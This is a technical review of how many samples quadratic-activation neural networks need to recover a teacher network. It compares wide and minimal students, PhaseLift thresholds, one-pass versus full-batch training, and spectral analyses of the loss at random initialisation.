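Others had already shown that wide quadratic networks are easy to train. As Martin, Bach and Biroli (2023) summarise in *On the Impact of Overparameterization*, Du and Lee proved in 2018 that the empirical loss has no spurious local minima when m ≥ d and the output weights are fixed. Soltanolkotabi, Javanmard and Lee proved the same for m ≥ 2d when the student also learns its output weights, and Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna did so for the population loss. Some earlier theorems require m > √(2n), where n is the number of samples, instead of a width based on d. With d = 100 and n = 300, this means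 at least 25 units.

Most of these theorems allow arbitrary labels, so they don't show whether a perfect fit generalises. Du and Lee bound the generalisation error for Gaussian inputs, but their bound shrinks like 1/√n. Halving it takes four times as many samples, and it stays above zero for any finite n.

*Stationary Points of Shallow Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation Function* (Gamarnik, Kızıldağ and Zadik, 2019) comes closest to giving a sample count. It studies the same teacher–student setting, but with a teacher whose weights span all d input directions, and proves that students whose matrix lacks full rank have a loss bounded away from zero. For such teachers, the fit becomes unique at d(d+1)/2 samples, which is enough to determine any symmetric matrix and comes to 5,050 at d = 100. If a one-unit teacher required as many, the wide student would need about seven times as many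 samples as a minimal student, for which around 700 are enough.

### When a perfect fit implies the teacher's function

A student with zero training loss satisfies x_kᵀ(A − A*)x_k = 0 for every sample. These are n linear equations in the d(d+1)/2 independent entries of the symmetric matrix A, so when n is smaller than d(d+1)/2, infinitely many symmetric matrices fit the samples. But the student's output is an average of squares, so A can't have negative eigenvalues, which excludes most of these matrices.

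The effect is easiest to see with a teacher that always outputs zero. If the student fits a label of zero, the average of the squares (w_j·x)² is zero, so every hidden unit's weight vector is perpendicular to x. One label therefore gives one equation for every unit. After the student fits d linearly independent samples, all its weights are zero and it matches the teacher. At d = 100, this takes 100 samples instead of 5,050. A one-unit teacher produces small labels for inputs nearly perpendicular to w*, and these labels constrain the student in much the same way.

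Roddenberry, Segarra and Kyrillidis (2020) demonstrated this with a 16 × 16 greyscale image in *Rank-One Measurements of Low-Rank PSD Matrices Have Small Feasible Sets*. They turned the image into a vector of 256 numbers and took 2,560 squared projections of it, about 8% of the 32,896 needed to determine an arbitrary symmetric matrix. They then looked for any matrix that fits the data, without preferring simple ones. Excluding negative eigenvalues let them recover the image almost perfectly, whereas allowing them gave only a faint likeness obscured by noise.

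Sarao Mannelli and colleagues tried to find the exact number. Their theorem concerns a one-unit teacher, a student with m ≥ d, Gaussian inputs and n = αd samples, as d goes to infinity:

- If α ≤ 2, the probability that some matrix other than A* also fits the data tends to 1.
- If α > 2, the probability that A* is the only matrix that fits has a positive limit.

For α > 2, the theorem guarantees only that the probability of success has a positive limit. That limit could be 0.9 or 0.001, so even taken at face value, the theorem does not show that a typical large student succeeds at α = 2.1.

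The proof is geometric. Suppose some other matrix A fits. Since A has no negative eigenvalues and A* has only one nonzero eigenvalue, A − A* has at most one negative eigenvalue. If it had none, d samples would force A = A*, as with the zero teacher. So it has exactly one, λ_d, with eigenvector v_d. Written in terms of the eigenvectors v_i, the fitting condition becomes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d-1}\lambda_i\,(x_k\cdot v_i)^2=|\lambda_d|\,(x_k\cdot v_d)^2\qquad\text{for every }k .$$

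This is the equation of a cone around v_d with an elliptical cross-section, and every sample has to lie on its surface. Changing a sample's sign leaves the squares unchanged, so we can flip samples until they all lie on the same half of the cone. We can then rescale each sample to lie on a flat slice perpendicular to v_d, which gives n points on the surface of an ellipsoid in d − 1 dimensions. No point on an ellipsoid's surface lies inside the shape that the other points span, so this A cannot exist if one of the flipped samples lies inside the cone that the others span.

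The threshold of n/d = 2 comes from a 1967 result by Thomas Cover and Bradley Efron on how many of n random vectors lie on the edges of the cone they span. When n is below 2d, nearly all of them do. When n is larger, the expected number of edges stays close to 2d, so out of 3d vectors about a third lie inside the cone.

The argument is incomplete in both directions. Below 2, it shows that the samples are arranged as they would be on an ellipsoid, but not that an ellipsoid passes through all of them. Above 2, the gap is more serious, because the choice of which samples to flip depends on the rival matrix's v_d, and so on the data. Cover and Efron's formula describes a typical set of flips, but a rival matrix needs only one favourable set. With d = 8 and n = 24, there are 390,656 ways to flip the samples onto one side of some plane, not counting reversals of all the signs. The proof would have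 to exclude rivals for all of them at once.

A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper by Sarao Mannelli and colleagues, similarly doubted that a rigorous proof was possible without using more information about A*. The claim that the teacher can be the only fit just above 2 is therefore better treated as a conjecture.

### Teachers with more than one hidden unit

For larger teachers, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues offer a counting argument. Start with the d(d+1)/2 distinct entries of A − A*. In the directions perpendicular to all the teacher's weight vectors, A* is zero, so A − A* has a block of size d − m* without negative eigenvalues. One can rotate the axes so that this block is diagonal, which removes its (d − m*)(d − m* − 1)/2 off-diagonal entries from the count. The entries that remain give the number of samples:

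$$n_c=\frac{d(d+1)}{2}-\frac{(d-m^*)(d-m^*-1)}{2}=d(m^*+1)-\frac{m^*(m^*+1)}{2}.$$

With d = 8, a symmetric matrix has 36 distinct entries. A one-unit teacher leaves a 7 × 7 block with 21 off-diagonal entries, so the student needs 36 − 21 = 15 samples, or about 1.9 per dimension. A two-unit teacher leaves a 6 × 6 block with 15 off-diagonal entries, so the student needs 21 samples, or about 2.6 per dimension. The number of samples needed reaches 36 when the teacher has m* = 7 units and stays there for larger teachers. When d is much larger than m*, the student needs about m* + 1 samples per dimension.

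Allowing for rotations of its hidden units, a teacher with m* units has dm* − m*(m* − 1)/2 free parameters, which is 8 for the one-unit teacher and 15 for the two-unit teacher. The rule exceeds this number by exactly d − m*. If the rule is right, the wide student, despite its extra capacity, needs fewer than d samples beyond the teacher's number of free parameters, however many units the teacher has.

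The rule is a heuristic for every m* above 1. The rotation that makes the block diagonal depends on the unknown matrix A, and the fitting equations mix this block with the other entries, so dropping the off-diagonal entries from the count is not justified. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot treat the two parts separately. The same conference's meta-review recommended accepting their paper on the condition that they mark which statements they had proved and which were conjectures or heuristics.

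The rule's scaling has firmer support. Roddenberry and colleagues proved that if a teacher has m* units and n exceeds some constant times m*d, then with high probability the teacher's matrix is the only one without negative eigenvalues that fits the samples. They note that Kabanava and others proved a stronger version in 2016. The result applies to a quadratic student of any width m ≥ m*, trained by any algorithm that reaches zero loss. It does not give the constant, so it confirms that the number of samples needed grows in proportion to m*d, but not that it equals m* + 1 per dimension. It also does not show whether the rule holds when the teacher's width grows with d.

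### Simulations

Sarao Mannelli and colleagues tested the counting rule by training wide students at d = 4, 8 and 16 with teachers of many sizes. Training takes longer to succeed as α approaches the threshold from above, so they estimated the threshold by extrapolation. They measured how long gradient descent took to bring the population loss below 10⁻⁵ at many values of α, fitted a power law to these times, and took the threshold to be the α at which the fitted time becomes infinite. The estimates follow the curves that the rule predicts, including the levelling-off once the teacher is about as wide as the input.

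For one-unit teachers, they also ran d = 32 and gave 95% confidence intervals:

| Input dimension d | Predicted threshold, 2 − 1/d | Estimated threshold | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.75 | 1.6 | 1.3 to 1.9 |
| 8 | 1.88 | 1.8 | 1.4 to 2.2 |
| 16 | 1.94 | 2.2 | 2.0 to 2.5 |
| 32 | 1.97 | 2.4 | 2.0 to 2.8 |

They consider these values close to the prediction. But the estimates rise faster than predicted, and for the two largest dimensions the prediction lies just below the interval. The faster rise may come from the method. Larger networks take longer to train, so the smallest α one can simulate is further from the threshold and the extrapolation is less accurate. The true limit could also be above 2, and four dimensions, the largest of them 32, are too few to decide.

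For their other check, they examined the shape of the loss directly with the string method, a technique from the study of rare events in physics. It joins two points with a curve, then moves the curve downhill, keeping the points along it evenly spaced, until it settles into the lowest path between the two ends. They used 100 points to join the student's initial matrix to the teacher's matrix, A*. If the training loss along the path reaches zero while the population loss is still positive, the path has met a matrix that fits the data but isn't the teacher's. The rest of the path then runs along the flat set of such matrices until it reaches A*. The method requires A* in advance, so it can be used to examine a loss but not to train a network.

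For a one-unit teacher, the counting rule gives 2d − 1 samples, or 7, 11 and 15 for d = 4, 6 and 8. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues ran the method ten times for each of these dimensions with 8, 12, 16 and 20 samples. As the sample size grew, the flat stretch of wrong solutions disappeared for one dimension after another, as the rule predicts. This is direct evidence that gradient descent at small d fails because it has too few samples, not because it gets stuck, though these dimensions are even smaller than those in the other simulations.

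Wang and Xu (2016) also get 2d − 1 in *Generalized phase retrieval*, but for a different problem, which is to identify any possible one-unit teacher from one fixed set of measurements. Their result therefore does not support the rule for wide students.

### PhaseLift and the figure of 2

Signal-processing researchers had been solving the same matrix problem for years without neural networks. PhaseLift is a method for phase retrieval that replaces the unknown vector w* by the unknown matrix A* = w*w*ᵀ, which makes the equations linear. It then finds

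$$\min_A\ \mathrm{tr}(A)\quad\text{subject to}\quad A\ \text{has no negative eigenvalues and}\ x_k^\top A\,x_k=y_k\ \text{for all }k .$$

This is a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem that standard software can solve. The matrices that satisfy its constraints are exactly those that a quadratic student with m ≥ d can represent with zero training loss. The trace in the objective is the average squared length of the student's weight vectors, so PhaseLift finds the fit with the smallest weights.

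The proofs for PhaseLift strengthen the case for the wide student. *PhaseLift* (2011) showed that the method recovers the vector from on the order of d log d samples. Candès and Li (2012) removed the logarithm in *Solving Quadratic Equations via PhaseLift*. They proved that once n exceeds some constant times d, a single set of inputs works for all teachers at once, with a probability of failure exponentially small in n. Their proof also shows that A* is the only matrix that satisfies the constraints, so minimising the trace is unnecessary.

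The proof assigns a coefficient c_k to every sample and adds up the matrices c_k x_k x_kᵀ to form a matrix Y. If a rival A* + H also fits the data, then x_kᵀHx_k = 0 for every k, so tr(YH) = 0 whatever the coefficients are. With the labels scaled to average 1, c_k is proportional to the label minus about 2.67, with labels above 9 replaced by zero. Most samples nearly perpendicular to w* then have negative coefficients, which makes Y strongly negative in all directions perpendicular to w*. In the directions that involve w*, the positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. The rival can only add output in the perpendicular directions, since A* is zero there, so this part of H makes tr(YH) negative. The rest of H is too small to compensate, so tr(YH) can be zero only if H is zero.

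Together with the theorem on training, this proves that a student with m ≥ d, trained by gradient flow from random weights, learns a one-unit teacher from a constant number of samples per dimension. For a minimal student with the same squared loss and uncapped quadratic activation, that is still a conjecture. Candès and Li don't specify the constant, so their proof doesn't establish whether it is below 7.

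Abbasi, Salehi and Hassibi (2019) calculated a constant for PhaseLift. In *Universality in Learning from Linear Measurements*, they argue that the threshold depends only on the mean and covariance of the matrices x_k x_kᵀ. It therefore stays the same if these are replaced with Gaussian random matrices that have the same mean and covariance, for which exact methods exist. The threshold they obtain is 3 samples per dimension for a one-unit teacher and 3m* for a teacher with m* units. They describe 3 as both necessary and sufficient, although their formal corollary covers only sufficiency.

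This conflicts with the theorem of Sarao Mannelli and colleagues for α between 2 and 3. If A* is the only matrix that fits, PhaseLift must return it. A positive chance of a unique fit at α = 2.5 would give PhaseLift a positive chance of success there, but Abbasi and colleagues conclude that it almost surely fails below 3 when d is large. The gap in the cone argument and the upward drift in the simulations make 3 the more plausible lower bound for a guaranteed unique fit. In both papers, the fit is not unique below 2.

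The simulated thresholds near 2 samples per dimension need not contradict a value of 3. Abbasi and colleagues point out that PhaseLift's error becomes extremely small well before the threshold, and a run counts as successful in the 2020 simulations once its population loss drops below 10⁻⁵. Gradient descent may also end at the teacher even though other solutions fit the samples, which would let the wide student succeed with fewer samples than a unique fit requires. So 2 samples per dimension is a fair description of wide students at d up to about 32, but for very large d it is safer to expect between 2 and 3, or slightly more.

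## Whether extra width or some other difference explains the gap

A minimal student needs about 7 samples per input dimension to learn a one-unit teacher by gradient descent, while a student with at least as many hidden units as input dimensions needs about 2. In their 2020 paper on wide students, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues offer this comparison as a theoretical justification for the benefits of overparametrisation. If the two experiments differ only in width, the extra width reduces the requirement by about 5 samples per dimension.

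The experiments differ in more than width. Correcting some of the other differences would shrink the gap and correcting others would widen it, so the figure of 5 does not reliably measure width's contribution. There is also good evidence that a wide student needs to reuse its data to learn from a number of samples proportional to d.

### How firm the two numbers are

For very large d, simulations give estimates of 13.8 samples per dimension for the minimal student and perhaps 3 for the wide one, which would make the gap about 11.

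Changing the loss closes a good part of the gap without adding units. Minimal students trained on the rescaled and Huber losses start to succeed at about 4 to 6 samples per dimension. The wide student has less to gain from a better loss, because the number of samples it needs depends mainly on which matrices fit the data exactly, and these are the same for every loss that is zero only at a perfect fit.

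The gap could also grow without limit if the minimal student's sample count on the plain squared loss grows like d log d. Width would then change how the sample count scales with d. Whether it does is still open, although the calculation behind 13.8 suggests that the minimal student's count doesn't grow this way.

### What else differed between the two experiments

The two 2020 papers use the same loss up to a constant factor, but they differ in several other ways:

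| | Minimal student | Wide student |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | 1 | at least d |
| Length of the weight vectors | fixed at the teacher's length | free |
| Input dimensions behind the sample count | 32 to 8,192 | 4 to 32 |
| Maximum number of steps at d = 32 | 7,500 | 100 million |
| How the sample count was estimated | share of runs that reach zero test error | extrapolation from training times |

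Fixing the length of the weights could help or hurt the minimal student. It leaves the student one less number to learn, but it also changes the loss surface. With unlimited data, the two effects cancel at the start of training. Suppose the teacher has length 1 and the student has squared length r and is almost perpendicular to the teacher. Under gradient flow without the constraint, the student's component along the teacher grows at rate 3 − 3r, and its length grows at rate 1 − 3r. The overlap therefore grows at the difference, which is 2 for every r. It also grows at rate 2 when the length is fixed.

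With finite data, constraining the student to a sphere may matter more. A free student that hasn't found the teacher shrinks to a squared length of about 1/3, so its outputs are smaller relative to the labels and samples with extreme labels have more influence. But there is some evidence that the constraint doesn't change the overall behaviour. Mignacco, Urbani and Zdeborová (2021), in *Stochasticity helps to navigate rough landscapes*, trained minimal students on the same loss with about 2 to 3 samples per dimension, and their results were qualitatively the same when they replaced the sphere with a penalty on long weight vectors.

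The wide student's hidden units can't easily be constrained to a sphere, because the proof that it always reaches zero training loss relies on rotating the units into one another until one has zero weights. That is impossible if every unit's weight vector has a fixed length. A matched comparison should therefore remove this constraint from the minimal student.

The time limits favour the wide student. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues stopped each minimal student after 1,500 log₂ d steps but let the wide students train for up to 2 × 10⁷ log₂ d. These step counts are not directly comparable because the two losses are scaled differently, but the scaling accounts for only part of the 13,000-fold difference. With a longer limit, some of the minimal student's slow runs would succeed instead of counting as failures, whereas the extrapolation used for the wide student already allows for slow runs.

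The difference in d also favours the wide student, since both students' sample counts rise with d in simulations. A random weight vector has an overlap of about 0.18 with the teacher at d = 32, compared with 0.011 at d = 8,192, so the minimal student starts much better aligned with the teacher at d = 32. Its count there is therefore probably well below 7. Both papers include simulations at d = 32, but neither compares the two students at that size.

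None of these differences looks large enough to remove the gap. The theory for large d, which involves no time limit or small networks, still predicts that the minimal student needs far more samples than the wide one. But the saving of 5 samples per dimension comes from comparing a large minimal student under a short time limit with a small wide student under a very long one.

### Width or data reuse

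Kovačević and colleagues write that it is unclear whether the advantage found in 2020 comes from overparametrisation or from data reuse. One-pass training of a minimal student needs on the order of d log d samples, while full-batch training of a wide student needs a constant times d. These two results differ in both width and data use, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of width.

Sarao Mannelli and colleagues could reply that data reuse can't explain the difference between 7 and 2 in their own comparison, because their minimal student also trained on the full batch. So did the minimal student in the older theorem they improve on, which guarantees success when n exceeds d by a factor of some power of log d.

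This reply works for the simulations but not for the scaling with d. To credit width with removing the log d factor, one would have to show that a minimal student still needs that factor under full-batch training. For the capped quadratic activation, Kovačević and colleagues proved that full-batch training of a minimal student succeeds with a number of samples proportional to d, while one-pass training needs d log d. In that setting, data reuse removes the factor without any extra units.

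Reusing samples reduces the number needed because escaping from a random start takes time proportional to log d. One-pass training needs fresh samples throughout that time, while full-batch training reuses the ones it has. As Kovačević and colleagues explain, earlier work had shown that using every sample twice effectively transforms the labels, which reduces the number of samples needed for some teachers. But a second pass doesn't remove the logarithm from the sample requirement when the teacher gives x and −x the same label, as a quadratic network does.

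### Width in one-pass training

One-pass training uses a new sample at every step, so it can test the effect of width without data reuse. The student descends the population loss, with some noise from individual samples. Two papers derive how the student's learning speed depends on its number of hidden units.

Both reduce the weights to a small set of overlaps. Let q_jl be the overlap between student unit j and teacher unit l, and let Q_jk be the overlap between student units j and k, so that Q_jj is the squared length of unit j. With six student units and three teacher units, there are 18 overlaps q_jl and 21 distinct overlaps Q_jk. As d grows, the number of weights grows too, but there are still only 39 overlaps, and they follow deterministic equations. Bocchi and colleagues found that simulations of such a network at d = 10,000 closely match the equations.

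They assume that the teacher's weight vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. While all the overlaps between different vectors are still small, the overlaps with the teacher follow

$$\frac{dq_{jl}}{dt}=\frac{4}{m}\,q_{jl}\left[1+\frac{2}{m^*}-\frac1m\Bigl(\sum_{k=1}^{m}Q_{kk}+2Q_{jj}\Bigr)\right],$$

where t is the learning rate (the step size) times the number of samples per dimension seen so far. The lengths adjust first, because they start at a sizeable value and so can change quickly. They all settle at Q_jj = m/(m + 2), which makes the term in round brackets equal to m. This cancels the 1 in the square brackets and leaves

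$$\frac{dq_{jl}}{dt}=\frac{8}{m\,m^*}\,q_{jl}.$$

At this point the student has lowered its loss as far as it can without aligning with the teacher, and the loss plateaus. Each overlap grows exponentially, at the same rate and independently of the others, until some are large enough to reduce the loss. The units of a wide student therefore search separately during the plateau.

Because the growth rate is 8/(m m*), a ten-unit student would need about ten times as many samples as a one-unit student to leave the plateau at a fixed learning rate. The network averages its units, so each of the ten receives a tenth of the gradient. A larger learning rate compensates for this. Using a three-unit teacher, Bocchi and colleagues searched numerically for the learning rate that leaves the plateau with the fewest samples and found that it grows in proportion to m. With this choice, m cancels, and only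 the teacher's width affects the growth rate.

A small benefit remains, because the units of a wider student together produce a slightly larger drop in the loss for the same growth in the overlaps. For a one-unit teacher, the relative drop in their formula is one third larger for a very wide student than for a minimal one. Because the overlaps grow exponentially, this saves only about 3% of the samples at d = 10,000. The plateau in the population loss also has a slightly larger share of downhill directions when the student is wider. At d = 1,000 with a one-unit teacher, it has one downhill direction for every 998 flat ones when m = 1, and one for every 993.5 on average when m = 10.

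Arnaboldi, Krzakala and colleagues (2024), in *Escaping mediocrity*, found a larger benefit by including the noise that larger steps create. They studied a one-unit teacher and kept every student unit at the teacher's length. Let s be the learning rate divided by m, which is the step size that each unit experiences. In their equations, each new sample increases the logarithm of a unit's overlap by

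$$\frac1d\bigl(4s-2V_m s^2\bigr),\qquad V_m=2+\frac2m+\frac{8}{m^2}.$$

The first term is the pull towards the teacher. The second comes from the random part of each step, which lengthens the weight vector in directions unrelated to the teacher. Scaling the vector back to its fixed length then reduces its overlap with the teacher. V_m measures this noise as the average of the student's squared error times the unit's squared weighted sum.

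Small steps waste samples and large steps add too much noise. The best compromise is s = 1/V_m, which gives a growth of 2/(V_m d) per sample. The logarithm of the overlap has to grow by about ½ log d, so leaving the plateau takes

$$n\approx\frac{V_m}{4}\,d\log d$$

samples, where log is the natural logarithm. The effect of width is then easy to tabulate:

| Student units m | V_m | Samples to leave the plateau | Samples per dimension at d = 10,000 |
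|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 3 d log d | about 28 |
| 2 | 5 | 1.25 d log d | about 12 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.75 d log d | about 7 |
| 10 | 2.28 | 0.57 d log d | about 5 |
| very many | 2 | 0.5 d log d | about 5 |

Extra units reduce V_m by making the student's output steadier. A single unit outputs the square of a Gaussian number, which varies a lot between samples and is largest when the unit's own weighted sum is large. Averaging many units removes most of this variation. The reduction can't exceed a factor of 6, and one extra unit already gives a factor of 2.4. Label noise of variance Δ lowers the maximum factor to (12 + Δ)/(2 + Δ), because averaging the student's units doesn't reduce the teacher's noise.

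The two papers agree once we account for their assumptions. Bocchi and colleagues' formula applies to small steps, where the noise is negligible, and makes the learning rate exactly proportional to m. In Arnaboldi and colleagues' calculation, the best learning rate grows faster than m for the first few units, which produces the factor of 6.

Width also protects against unlucky starts. For a minimal student, d times the squared initial overlap is the square of a single Gaussian variable. Its average is 1, but in one start out of ten it is below 0.016. At d = 10,000, such a start needs about 45% more samples than one with the average value. With many units, the squared overlap averaged over units barely varies between runs.

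When Arnaboldi and colleagues also let the student learn how much weight to give each hidden unit in its output, students with 20 and 50 units left the plateau at about the same time as before. In simulations of one-unit and two-unit students at d = 3,000, adding the remaining randomness of finite networks to the equations hardly changed the escape time either.

Arnaboldi and colleagues conclude that overparametrisation improves the sample count only by a constant factor, which is right about the scaling with d. But the gap between 7 and 2 is also a constant factor, 3.5, and a factor of 6 is larger than that. Their result shows that extra units don't remove the logarithm without data reuse, but it doesn't show that width is unimportant at practical sizes.

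One-pass training is also an incomplete test of width. Wide students have no spurious minima, but with a one-unit teacher the population loss has none even for a minimal student, so one-pass training removes the obstacle that width is supposed to overcome. The student still has to escape a plateau, and extra units speed up the escape only by improving the step size.

Setting the results side by side separates the two effects for one-unit teachers:

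| | Minimal student | Wider student |
|---|---|---|
| One-pass training | 3 log d samples per dimension | 0.5 log d samples per dimension |
| Full-batch training | about 7 in simulations, perhaps 13.8 for very large d | about 2 to 3 |

The one-pass row gives the number of samples the student needs to leave the plateau, and the full-batch row gives the number it needs to match the teacher, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The wider student in the one-pass row has many units, but their number stays fixed as d grows, whereas the one in the full-batch row has at least d units. Neither one-pass analysis covers a hidden layer as wide as the input. Still, the table suggests that reusing the data removes the logarithm and that width then lowers the constant.

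### Saving samples without extra width

Changing the training method can also lower the number of samples the minimal student needs, so extra width is not the only way to do it. One of the simplest changes is to add noise.

Mignacco and colleagues kept the minimal student and compared full-batch gradient descent with three noisy methods. Multi-pass stochastic gradient descent computes each step from a random subset of the samples, called a mini-batch, and uses every sample many times. A persistent variant keeps each sample in or out of the mini-batch for a while. The Langevin algorithm uses all the samples and adds random noise to every step. For some settings of the mini-batch size, the persistence time and the amount of noise, the noisy methods learned the teacher perfectly where full-batch gradient descent failed.

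They introduced the persistent variant because ordinary mini-batch noise vanishes as the steps get smaller. With very small steps, the weights hardly move over many different mini-batches, so the student is effectively trained on the full batch. In the persistent variant, each left-out sample typically stays out of the loss for a fixed time τ, so the noise remains however small the steps are. This also makes it possible to describe the training exactly in the limit of large d.

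This seems to conflict with Arnaboldi and colleagues' finding that randomness doesn't help a one-pass student escape its plateau, but the obstacles are different. The plateau is a flat region of the population loss, with no local minima for noise to help the student escape. With only 2 or 3 samples per dimension, the empirical loss has many local minima. A minimum of the loss on all the samples is usually not a minimum of the loss on a subset, so changing the subset can free a trapped student.

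The experiments also show how rough that surface is. Mignacco and colleagues started some students with a substantial overlap with the teacher, to imitate the common practice of starting from a spectral guess. Gradient descent could get stuck very close to the teacher, while starts with less overlap sometimes led to perfect recovery. Starting near the equator is therefore not the minimal student's only difficulty at these sample counts.

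Their theory covers only such informed starts, because training from a random start takes time that grows with log d. The results therefore don't give a sample count to compare with the 7 samples per dimension for the minimal student or the 2 for the wide one. But they show that the minimal student's failures at 2 to 3 samples per dimension are partly due to the training method, since changing only the method can prevent them.

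Message passing needs far fewer samples than the wide student. Chen and colleagues proved that its threshold from random starts is 1.13 samples per dimension. Message passing has no extra units and reuses all the samples in every round, as does full-batch training of a minimal student, so neither width nor data reuse can explain its advantage over the minimal student.

It differs from gradient descent in two relevant ways. It uses the fact that each label fixes a projection up to its sign. In each round, it replaces the missing sign by a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how confident it is in its current guess. For a label y and a current estimate u of the projection, it uses

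$$\sqrt{y}\,\tanh(\mu\,u\sqrt{y}),$$

where μ grows as the overall estimate improves. Early on, the hyperbolic tangent is close to 0, so the method commits to almost nothing. Gradient descent has no such caution. It starts fitting every label at once, including those for which it has the sign wrong.

The other difference is the correction that stops message passing from counting the same evidence twice. A minimal student loses its downhill direction by fitting individual labels, so it is plausible that the correction removes the same obstacle as extra width, but none of these papers tests that directly.

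Sarao Mannelli and colleagues write that message passing would gain nothing from overparametrisation. They give no proof, but the claim is reasonable for the version that uses the exact form of the teacher, because that version already makes the best use of the correct one-unit model. A wider model would only add possibilities already known to be wrong. The researchers also speculate that other benefits of overparametrisation in deep learning might be limited to methods based on gradient descent. If so, width is better understood as compensating for a weakness of gradient descent than as adding information about the teacher.

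### An experiment that would isolate width

A controlled experiment would train students of several widths, from m = 1 to m = d, on the same datasets. The students would all have free weights, the same loss, the same distribution of initial weights and the same definition of success. Because the network averages its units, the learning rate would have to grow with m, as it does in the gradient flow that Sarao Mannelli and colleagues analyse. After this adjustment, every run should have the same training time, long enough that doubling it doesn't change the results.

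For each width, one would measure the number of samples per dimension at which half the runs succeed, and repeat this at several input dimensions. Input dimensions of a few thousand are realistic, since at d = 2,048 a student with m = d has about 4.2 million weights, which is small for a modern network. Plotting the samples per dimension against log d would show whether the gap between the widths shrinks, stays the same or grows.

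Three further comparisons would separate the possible explanations:

- Running the same widths with one-pass training, with the best learning rate for each, would show how much of the saving needs data reuse.
- Giving every student the constrained phase that Bonnaire and colleagues used for minimal students would remove the help that small networks get from their initial overlap.
- Giving the minimal student several random starts would show whether the wide student is just making more attempts.

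The comparison with several starts matters because a student with 32 units has as many weights as 32 minimal students. Suppose a minimal student at d = 32 succeeds in 5% of runs at some sample count. With 32 independent starts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%. The experimenter can identify the successful run without knowing the teacher, because above d + 1 samples only the teacher's function gives zero training loss. If 32 minimal students did as well as one 32-unit student on the same data, the benefit of width would come from repeated attempts. If the wide student still needed fewer samples, the advantage would have to come from interaction between its units, as the proof that it has no spurious minima suggests.

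## How many extra hidden units are needed, and what they cost in training time

A student as wide as the input dimension d always reaches zero training loss, but it uses d² weights to learn a one-unit teacher that has only d. A much narrower student can also learn the teacher. With a number of samples proportional to d, the training loss has no spurious minima once the student has on the order of log d hidden units, and in simulations at d = 50 three units were enough. The extra units slow training mainly near the end, as the student converges to the teacher.

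### Unlimited data

With unlimited data, no extra hidden units are needed. Martin and colleagues proved that gradient flow on the population loss recovers the teacher's function with probability 1 whenever the student has at least as many hidden units as the teacher (m ≥ m*), provided the initial weights are drawn from a distribution with a density.

The proof lists every point where training could stop. At each one, the student's matrix A has the same eigenvectors as the teacher's matrix A*, and each eigenvalue of A is either zero or the corresponding eigenvalue of A* plus a common shift. The shift partly makes up for the directions the student misses. It equals the sum of the teacher's eigenvalues in those directions divided by k + 2, where k is the number of directions the student uses.

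Suppose the teacher has two units and its matrix A* has eigenvalues 3 and 1. A one-unit student can stop with eigenvalue 3 + 1/3 in the stronger direction or 1 + 3/3 = 2 in the weaker one. The second point is a saddle, because turning the student towards the stronger direction lowers the loss. A random start therefore almost surely ends at the first point. A two-unit student can represent both directions. Wherever its matrix A is missing one of them, the loss has a downhill direction, so training always ends at A = A*.

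If units beyond m* help a student recover the teacher, they must therefore do so by smoothing out the irregularities that a finite sample adds to the loss.

### Curvature at a random start

Annesi and colleagues examined those irregularities at the moment training begins. They calculated the Hessian at random weights for students and teachers of any fixed width, in the limit of large d, with the loss

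$$L_a=\frac12\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\bigl(f_*(x_k)-f(x_k)\bigr)^2}{a+f_*(x_k)} .$$

With a = 1, the loss is the same as the one Bonnaire and colleagues used for minimal students, up to a constant factor. The question is how many samples per dimension are needed for the Hessian's BBP transition to reveal the teacher's direction.

Extra units help because they remove a source of noise. In all but one of the m independent ways of combining the student's units, each sample adds this much curvature along its own input:

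$$c_k=\frac{2}{m}\cdot\frac{f(x_k)-f_*(x_k)}{a+f_*(x_k)} ,$$

and in the remaining one, 3f(x_k) replaces f(x_k). At a random start, the student's output has nothing to do with the teacher, so its variation between samples only blurs the signal. As in one-pass training, averaging many units removes most of this variation, and the output stays close to 1. What remains is proportional to (1 − y)/(a + y), which depends only on the label y.

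Spectral methods build this kind of matrix on purpose. With a = 0, the expression becomes (1 − y)/y. Apart from its sign, this is the function T(y) in Mondelli and Montanari's spectral method at 0.5 samples per dimension, where the method starts to work.

For very wide students, the transition happens at

$$\alpha=\frac{m^*(a+1)}{2}$$

samples per dimension. The formula assumes that the width, though large, stays far below d. As a approaches 0, the threshold falls to m*/2, which is the weak-recovery limit. For a one-unit teacher, it is 0.5. A single look at the curvature of a randomly initialised wide student is thus as informative as the best possible method for weak recovery, even though the student's architecture doesn't match the teacher's.

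However, the gain from width can be small. With a = 1, the threshold is 1.13 for a minimal student and 1 for a very wide one, about a tenth lower. Lowering a from 1 towards 0 halves the wide student's threshold, so the choice of loss matters more here than the number of units, as it did for minimal students.

The 2020 comparison of minimal and wide students used the plain squared loss. When a is very large, L_a is almost proportional to that loss, and the threshold given by the formula grows without limit. This suggests that for large d, the plain loss has no informative curvature at a random start at any fixed number of samples per dimension, however many units the student has (as long as m is much smaller than d). The cause is the same extreme labels that mislead a student trained on the correlation loss. If so, the wide student's advantage in that comparison must come from the shape of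 the loss later in training.

Adding units doesn't always lower the threshold. Solving the equations of Annesi and colleagues for a = 0.5 and a one-unit teacher gives a threshold of about 0.73 samples per dimension for a ten-unit student and 0.75 in the limit of infinite width. Such increases are small and occur near or beyond the width at which the transition changes character.

In narrow students, the transition is usually gradual, with the eigenvector's overlap with the teacher growing from zero as α passes the threshold, while in wide students the overlap jumps straight to a sizeable value. The difference lies in how the density of eigenvalues vanishes at the lower edge of the bulk. When the transition is gradual, the density falls to zero like a square root, so the edge is well populated. When it is sudden, the density decays exponentially, leaving a very thin tail at the edge.

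A network of realistic size has too few eigenvalues to fill that tail. With a square-root edge, the smallest bulk eigenvalue typically lies within about d^(−2/3) of its limiting position, which is 0.01 at d = 1,000. With an exponentially thin tail, the distance is of order 1/log d, or about 0.14 at d = 1,000 and still 0.07 at d = 1,000,000. The teacher's eigenvalue can therefore separate from the actual bulk eigenvalues before it passes the theoretical edge. In Annesi and colleagues' simulations of a minimal student, the predicted threshold was accurate for gradual transitions but much too high for sudden ones.

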